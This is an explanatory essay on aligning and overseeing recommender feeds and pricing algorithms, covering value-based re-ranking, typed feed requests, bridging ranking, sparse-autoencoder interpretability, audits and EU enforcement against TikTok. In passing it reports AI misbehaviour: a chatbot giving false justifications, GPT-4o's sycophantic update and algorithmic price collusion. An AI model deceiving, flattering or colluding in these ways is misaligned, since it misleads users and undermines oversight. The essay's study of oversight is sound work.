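Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings matched their answers to a questionnaire about their personal values only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39. Someone may value tradition and still not want to read about it. Users would therefore not always reject a feed that conflicts with their personal values, like those Epstein and colleagues found on X.

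The scoring also fails to distinguish a post that contradicts a value from one that has nothing to do with it, since both get a 0 for that value. For the woman who gave caring a weight of 1, a post mocking the homeless would rank the same as the bus timetable, unless it also expressed a value she had marked down. Posts that express many values can score points for each, so purely informational posts tend to rank lower. In the experiment, the re-ranked feeds expressed more of every value on average.

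A feed can only choose among existing posts, while an assistant can rewrite an answer that breaks a principle. The experiments reordered a few hundred posts that X's algorithm had already selected, so the sliders could not promote a value that none of those posts expressed.

### Asking for a different feed in words

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type what they want, such as funny posts that aren't mean. Their method adds one term to the usual ranking score:

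new score = engagement score + w × v

Here v estimates how satisfied this user would be with the item, given the request, and w is the weight given to the request. The platform could choose w or let the user choose it.

A language model could estimate v by reading the request and each item, but large platforms have billions of items, and the model would have to evaluate every one whenever anyone typed a new request. Carroll and colleagues therefore had language models make many of these estimates in advance, then trained a model that needs much less compute to imitate them, a technique called *distillation*.

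The researchers used a public collection of 32 million ratings of about 87,000 films. One language model wrote a summary of each film. A second model invented requests that real users in the collection might make, in ten categories that ranged from a mood for one evening to a permanent ban on war films. A third model scored how well randomly chosen films met each request. This produced 220,000 examples.

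They used these examples to train two models, one that turns a request into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a film. Training adjusts both models until the dot product of the two lists is close to the language model's score. The system can compute the films' lists ahead of time, so when a user types a request, it needs one model call to convert the request instead of 87,000 calls. Feeds find their first pool of candidates the same way, so a request, unlike the sliders in the experiments on X, can bring in items that the engagement system would never have retrieved.

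To measure how far requests could steer a feed, the researchers took pairs of users and tried to make one person's recommendations resemble the other's. Ordinary filters for genre and decade closed most of the gap. A language model that typed up to three requests cut the remaining gap by about 30% to 45%.

They also ran a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and typed requests:

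| Measure | Filters only | With requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Films they had already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

The last difference was not statistically significant, so requests had no clear effect on engagement. But a sample of 19 is too small to rule out a moderate loss, and film enthusiasts recruited partly through personal contacts may be unusually good at describing what they like. The researchers also gave the request nearly all the weight (w = 0.995), so they tested something close to a search engine and learned little about how to balance requests against engagement.

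Users' sense of control is also weak evidence that they have it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied, and other research in which users didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked. The drop in films already seen is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how people felt about the system.

Typed requests let users tell a feed what is wrong, which is part of what makes a chat assistant easier to align. Designers also don't have to guess which changes in taste a person would accept, as they did with Carroll's earlier penalty on preference shifts, although a request typed after months on a feed may already reflect the feed's influence. But a request to a feed may have to govern thousands of items that the user never thought about, rather than the one answer covered by a request to an assistant.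 *CTRL-Rec* can't yet handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as making half of it news. Carroll and colleagues also cite findings that people rarely use the controls that platforms already offer, which often don't work.

### Posts that both sides approve of

Surveys, sliders and requests serve one user at a time. A feed can satisfy every user and still leave them hating each other, so some researchers want an objective for the whole group. *Bridging-based ranking* places items higher when people who usually disagree approve of them.

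Suppose half of a platform's users are left-wing and half are right-wing. Post A is liked by 90% of the left and 20% of the right, while post B is liked by 50% of each. Ranking by average approval puts A first, 55% to 50%. A simple bridging rule might score each post by its approval in the group that likes it less, which puts B first, 50% to 20%. X and the online discussion tool Polis have used bridging algorithms with varying success, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024).

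*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested bridging and related ideas on a large scale. Its organizers chose three ranking algorithms through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. A browser extension then altered participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. The table shows how each algorithm affected an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations (SD), compared with 2,729 people whose feeds stayed the same:

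| Change to the feed | People | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Raise posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Raise those posts and lower insults and outrage | 1,400 | −0.042 SD |
| Add posts that defy stereotypes of the two parties | 1,391 | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties would value | 1,433 | Not significant |
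| Add news from 95 credible, politically varied sources | 1,444 | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, similar to the one Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but it came after months of use. Part of the effect was that people felt cooler toward their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

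The evidence is weaker for bridging than for changing feeds in general. The fourth algorithm is the closest to bridging in the strict sense, because it used a language model to judge what average Democrats and Republicans would both find valuable. It had no significant effect, while two others did, one of which simply supplied news. But all five algorithms were estimated to reduce polarization, and the experiment was too small to distinguish the algorithms' effects.

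The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes. Even if nothing had really changed, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent outcomes would pass the test that the polarization result passed. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, so an algorithm can make people a little less hostile but also make them enjoy their feeds a little less. The decline was mainly among people who got extra news or posts that defied stereotypes.

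The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform could achieve more than the experiment's browser extension did. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If a whole platform changed its ranking, less polarized users might share less polarizing posts, and writers would have a reason to produce posts that appeal across divides. These effects are plausible, but the experiment could not test them.

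### Who decides what counts as good?

Each of these methods gives someone a choice that can change what millions of people see. Someone at Meta picked the survey question. Researchers picked the 19 values and the language model that detects them, and that model may favor Western interpretations. Bridging requires someone to decide which groups matter. A ranking that bridges Democrats and Republicans may not reduce divisions between young and old, and it can rank an accurate report of discrimination low because one side doesn't want to hear it.

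Leaving everything to users doesn't avoid the problem. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* raises the question of whether a platform should refuse to show dieting videos to someone who wants them but appears to have an eating disorder. It also lists people who make content and people who never use the platform among those whose interests count, and a survey of viewers leaves out both groups.

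YouTube decided that satisfaction was not enough, because people may be very satisfied with videos it doesn't want to recommend, such as those claiming that the Earth is flat. It pays trained evaluators to judge videos according to public guidelines, trains a model on their judgments, and uses that model to demote misinformation. This is closer to how developers train chat assistants than viewer surveys are, because the evaluators apply rules that the company wrote. After YouTube began demoting such videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching them when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to.

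Many people would welcome that result, but the same method could demote criticism of a government. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* acknowledges that a platform or government could use its method to force values on a population. It also raises the risk that users will filter out every value they disagree with, and suggests limiting how far each person's settings can move their feed from what others see, though someone would have to set that limit too.

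### Why would a company adopt any of this?

Engagement is hard for platforms to give up. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform and keep using it longer than people with unranked feeds. Company teams also often have short-term engagement targets. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* acknowledges that even where platforms measure other things, engagement often dominates launch decisions.

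But those experiments compare ranking by engagement with no ranking. They don't show that a company loses by adding human judgments to an engagement-based feed, and some evidence suggests that it can gain. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Companies also sometimes accept a loss on one measure to improve another. YouTube's views fell by 20% when it began to rank by watch time, but it kept the change.

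*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found that its algorithms reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X. The researchers don't know why. The changes are small, but the increase on X suggests that its own ranking was not getting as much engagement as it could. That gain does not offset the loss for Facebook's owner. The algorithm closest to strict bridging reduced time even on X, so a company could not count on that version to pay for itself.

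This explains why the platforms described here use human judgments to adjust the engagement objective rather than replace it. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommender's two goals, but that doesn't show how much engagement YouTube gives up for it. A company has good reason to pursue better judgments when they also bring people back, but otherwise it would have to accept a loss that its rivals might not.

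The conflict is plainer in pricing software. Customers asked to rate a price would nearly always prefer a lower one, so a seller that maximized their ratings would soon sell at a loss. Human judgments can improve a feed partly because the platform and its users both want users to see good posts.

Some of the Challenge's researchers are building GreenEarth rather than waiting for the large platforms. This set of open-source tools would let people on Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose or create feeds of this kind. Users could then switch to a feed with a different objective even if the platform kept its own, but only those who look for one would benefit.

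## Which forms of oversight work on a system that never speaks?

A platform that gives its feed a better objective still has to check what the feed does. Researchers have developed many ways to check chat assistants, but several of them depend on language. Those that examine a system's internal workings, its behavior or its effects on people can also work on a ranker or a pricing algorithm.

### Methods that depend on language

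Someone who distrusts an assistant's answer can ask for an explanation. The explanation may be false, like the justifications from the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, but the person can ask follow-up questions and look for contradictions. A ranker only produces a score for each item. Many apps add labels such as "because you watched this", but Spišák, Peška and colleagues point out in *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) that most methods of explaining recommendations justify them after the fact, so a label can sound plausible without describing how the ranker reached its score.

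Developers also read the reasoning that an assistant writes before it answers. Fish and colleagues studied a language model's written plan for setting prices and found that editing the plan changed the prices. Most rankers write nothing, and the table inside a Q-learning algorithm contains only estimates of profit. Some of Kuaishou's recommenders do write out their reasoning, but the text helps only if it reflects what determines their choices.

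To see how an assistant treats a lonely teenager, a tester can write a message as one and get an answer in seconds. A feed responds to a history of behavior, so the tester has to build that history by watching some videos and skipping others. The tester also cannot repeat the test exactly, because by the next day the feed has new videos to choose from and more records of what other people watched. Pricing software is easier to test, since a researcher can change a rival's price and observe the response, as Calvano and colleagues did in their simulations.

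Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests. A feed gets no requests to refuse, and if it leaves out one video it has to show another. The nearest equivalent is a filter that removes banned posts, but it does nothing about posts that are harmful only in large numbers. In November 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), the Commission's investigators deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A seller can't refuse to set a price either. It can cap the price, but prices below the cap may still result from tacit collusion.

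### Looking inside a recommender

Interpretability research doesn't need a system that talks. Many recommenders summarize each user as a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a single interest rarely has a number to itself. Suppose a store's system represents "dog lover" as (1, 0) and "new parent" as (0.6, 0.8). A shopper who is 70% dog lover and 30% new parent gets

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.24)

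Neither 0.88 nor 0.24 stands for dogs or babies. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers and mix many more interests.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo the mixing. It is a small neural network that rewrites each embedding as a much longer list, made up mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Training minimizes

(error in the rebuilt embedding)² + λ × (sum of the entries in the long list)

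where λ sets how strongly the training favors lists with few and small entries. Ideally, each position in the long list, called a *feature*, stands for one interest. Researchers developed this use of the tool on language models and have recently applied it to recommenders.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, trained small recommenders on film and music histories. For each film genre, they looked for the autoencoder feature that correlated best with it. In one model the average correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the recommender's own internal numbers. It was 0.71 for horror and 0.29 for crime. Other features responded to *Star Wars* films, Japanese anime or films from the 1980s, although the recommender had learned only from who watched what.

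A correlation doesn't prove that a feature affects the ranking, so the researchers also changed features and checked whether the recommendations changed accordingly. When they raised the science fiction feature far enough, one user's whole list became science fiction. Small changes usually reduced accuracy and the range of films recommended by less than 10%, but large ones could reduce them by much more.

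Spišák and colleagues tried the tool on two common types of recommender, and it worked better on one than on the other. In the first type, 32 active features per user preserved 95% of the recommender's accuracy, and raising a feature moved recommendations toward a theme without discarding the user's tastes. In the second, one way of choosing which feature to raise failed completely, and an alternative gave weaker results than in the first. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method tested on one platform's system will work on another's.

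Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon tested a sparse autoencoder on imaginary shoppers whose habits they already knew (*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, 2026). A language model wrote purchase histories for 100,000 shoppers, each with two to six of 75 habits, and the researchers trained a recommender on these histories. The sparse autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 habits from the recommender's embeddings. It was less accurate about how strongly each habit applied to each shopper. Its estimates scored 0.58 for similarity to the truth, while the best possible score for a simple linear method was 0.78.

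Kozaczuk and colleagues also used purchase records from about 5,000 US consumers to search for people who had recently become parents or moved house. The consumers ranked highest were on average 5.3 times as likely to have reported the event as the group as a whole. An auditor could use such a search to find out whether a feed's embeddings reveal who is pregnant or depressed. Anyone else with access to the data could do the same, a privacy risk the researchers acknowledge. They add that once sensitive features have names, a company can find and remove them.

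Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, looked inside a recommender for a known fault, the tendency to favor already popular items. They invented some users who liked only the most popular 10% of items and others who liked only the least popular 10%. They then found the features that responded most differently to the two groups and adjusted them, which gave less popular items fairer exposure with little loss of accuracy. An auditor could try the same with invented histories of compulsive viewing, but would first need to know what compulsive viewing looks like in the records.

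Most of this research uses small models and public data. In a related area, *AgentX* (2026) reports that the best recommender designs on public data did not always rank in the same order on an advertising company's data. Companies already run simpler checks on working platforms. *FORTE* (2026) describes how Pinterest's engineers test a ranker that handles about half of the company's traffic. Every day they measure how much the predictions worsen without each input. They found that the ranker relied disproportionately on historical signals, then used the same check to confirm that a redesign had made it rely more on other information.

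These methods reveal what a recommender has recorded about people and items. *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026) goes further by breaking down the difference between two items' scores into contributions from named features, which helps explain why one ranks above the other. An alignment researcher would also want to know whether a long-horizon system tracks how someone's tastes are likely to change and chooses posts accordingly. Kozaczuk and colleagues studied one snapshot of each user and left changes over time to future work.

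### Watching what a feed does

Auditors can learn a lot about a system without access to its internals. For example, they can create automated accounts and record what the feed shows them. Suppose an auditor runs 40 accounts that behave identically, except that half watch every sad video to the end and half skip them. After 500 videos, sad ones make up 30% of the first group's feeds and 4% of the second's. Watching sad videos must have caused nearly all of the difference, because the auditor controlled everything else about the accounts.

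This test can't measure how many real people watch that way or how the videos affect them, because the accounts have no moods or tastes. A platform might also recognize the accounts and treat them differently. Commission officials told reporters that they keep their specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

In *data donation*, real people give researchers a copy of their viewing history or install a browser extension that records their feed, as Milli and colleagues' participants did on Twitter. If the donors also answer a survey, researchers can check whether the feed fits what the donors want. But the record covers only the feed each person had, so researchers can't tell from it whether the feed created an interest or matched one the person already had. Donors are volunteers, and people who are ashamed of what they watch may be less likely to take part.

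Automated accounts and donated histories can fill some of each other's gaps. An automated account could replay a donated history with one change, such as skipping the first sad video, to estimate how the person's feed might have developed otherwise.

Neither approach is good at detecting slow changes in people. A platform can detect them by keeping a *long-running control group*, a random share of users who stay on an older version of the system for months or years. Suppose a platform launches 20 changes a year, and each lowers users' well-being by 0.01 standard deviations. A survey of 10,000 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about 0.04, so each change would look harmless in its own test. After a year the total would be 0.2, which the same survey would easily detect by comparing the control group with everyone else. If the survey also covered tastes, it could detect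 unintended shifts in preferences.

A control group still can't reveal harm that reaches both groups, such as more hostile posts from writers who have learned what the ranking rewards. The comparison also becomes harder to interpret as the control group's older system ages, because that system may serve people worse for lack of maintenance. Only the platform can run a control group, so outsiders depend on it to do so and to share the results.

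Withholding changes from people can also be wrong. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The review found that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him, but a company has much less excuse for withholding a safety measure than for withholding a new feature with unknown effects. Platforms could adopt a rule from many drug trials, in which an independent committee reviews the results along the way and can stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

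### Checking the whole loop

Engineers of aircraft and chemical plants use *systems safety*, which treats an accident as a loss of control over a whole system, not just the failure of a part. They ask what quantity each safeguard should keep within limits and whether anyone measures it. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* applies this approach to the feedback loop between a recommender and its users, and links widely reported failures of recommenders to flaws in how the systems handle that loop.

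TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes is *dispersion*, software that avoids showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. To rate the remaining risk in its safety report for 2025, TikTok used the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that the rules allow. As Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the number of removals doesn't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

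TikTok was therefore checking its safeguard against the wrong measurement. A better measurement would be how often users get long runs of such videos and how long those runs last. The Commission concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

This kind of analysis can find a missing measurement before anyone has proved harm, and it works equally well on an assistant. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering update to GPT-4o. But estimating how much harm a gap causes still takes an experiment.

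### The errors of human reviewers

Companies often respond to doubts about an automated system by adding human reviewers. In *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (2025), Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues argue that these reviewers can introduce their own errors. In recommenders, people mostly judge the quality of data or search results before the system learns from them. A small mistake at that stage can lead to poor recommendations, which produce poor data for the next round of training.

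Kennedy and colleagues cite a study in which human overseers made the correct decision only about half the time, mainly because they put their organization's goals ahead of principles for responsible AI. That study covered algorithmic decision-making in general, and Kennedy and colleagues say research on human oversight of recommenders is still immature. The problem could well be worse at a platform, where a reviewer's employer earns money from engagement.

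Reviewers of feeds also need to see whole sequences of videos, ideally with some information about the viewer. If they judge videos one at a time, they may correctly approve each of 200 videos about dieting and never learn that one girl saw them all in a week. The Commission's investigators analyzed about 20,000 TikTok videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but that method would be far too slow for checking a feed every day.

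### Which methods carry over

| Method | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the system | Does not transfer | A ranking or a price comes with no explanation from the system |
| Reading its reasoning | Does not transfer | Most rankers and pricing algorithms write none, though a few newer ones do |
| Testing it with prompts | Transfers with changes | Testers have to invent a user's history or change a rival's price |
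| Training it to refuse | Does not transfer | A feed has to show something, and a seller has to charge something |
| Sparse autoencoders | Transfers with changes | They can find interests and habits, but how well depends on the type of recommender |
| Data donated by users | Transfers | Chat logs and feed records both contain what people really saw |
| Long-running control groups | Transfers | They need only random assignment and a measure of how people are doing |
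| Systems-safety analysis | Transfers | It examines the loop between system and user, whether or not they converse |
| Human review | Transfers with changes | Reviewers have to judge sequences as well as single items |

The most serious loss is refusal training, because it is the only method in the table that stops harm as it happens. The methods that transfer fully mostly find harm afterward, and they rely on data that companies hold.

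### Who gets to look?

AI companies have begun to voluntarily give some outsiders internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

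The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission power over the largest platforms, those that 10% of the EU's population use each month. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Breaking the rules can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

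The weakness of risk assessments is that companies write their own. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that covered rabbit holes, extended use and dangerous challenges, so Isola could not reconstruct how the company had judged rabbit holes. The Commission made a similar complaint about Meta in a preliminary finding on scam advertisements, issued on December 3, 2026. Meta's first four annual assessments had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged throughout, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

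Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that the November 2026 finding on rabbit holes was the fifth preliminary finding, and that TikTok had not yet faced far-reaching consequences. TikTok settled the advertising part of the case in December 2025 with binding commitments. Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* dates the finding on researchers' access to data to October 2025. The other two preliminary findings, from February and July 2026, concern addictive design and the protection of minors.

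In the February finding, the Commission said TikTok should disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission asked for a change to the recommender's objective, so that it bases recommendations on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. TikTok can still contest both findings.

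The Commission used its legal powers to obtain internal documents that outside researchers could not have demanded. One official said the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This fits the rest of the evidence, because a feed's harms depend on what people see and how it affects them, which the code does not show. An evaluator working inside a platform, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, would probably learn most from the results of past experiments and control groups.

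Published code is of more limited use because it can reveal a rule that favors certain accounts or a weight that rewards arguments, but not what the ranker has learned from its data. It also goes out of date. X released code in May 2026 and new weights in August, and in October Elon Musk announced two more changes to the ranking, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported. An auditor would have to keep checking that the published version matches the one in use.

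The public can't fully check the Commission's work either. As of March 2026, the Commission had not published the full text of its February finding, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). METR's staff can publish their own reports on Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to give them access.

The two kinds of oversight now overlap. In August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine and added it to the services under its strictest rules. OpenAI must therefore assess ChatGPT's effects on users' mental well-being, as TikTok must for its feed.
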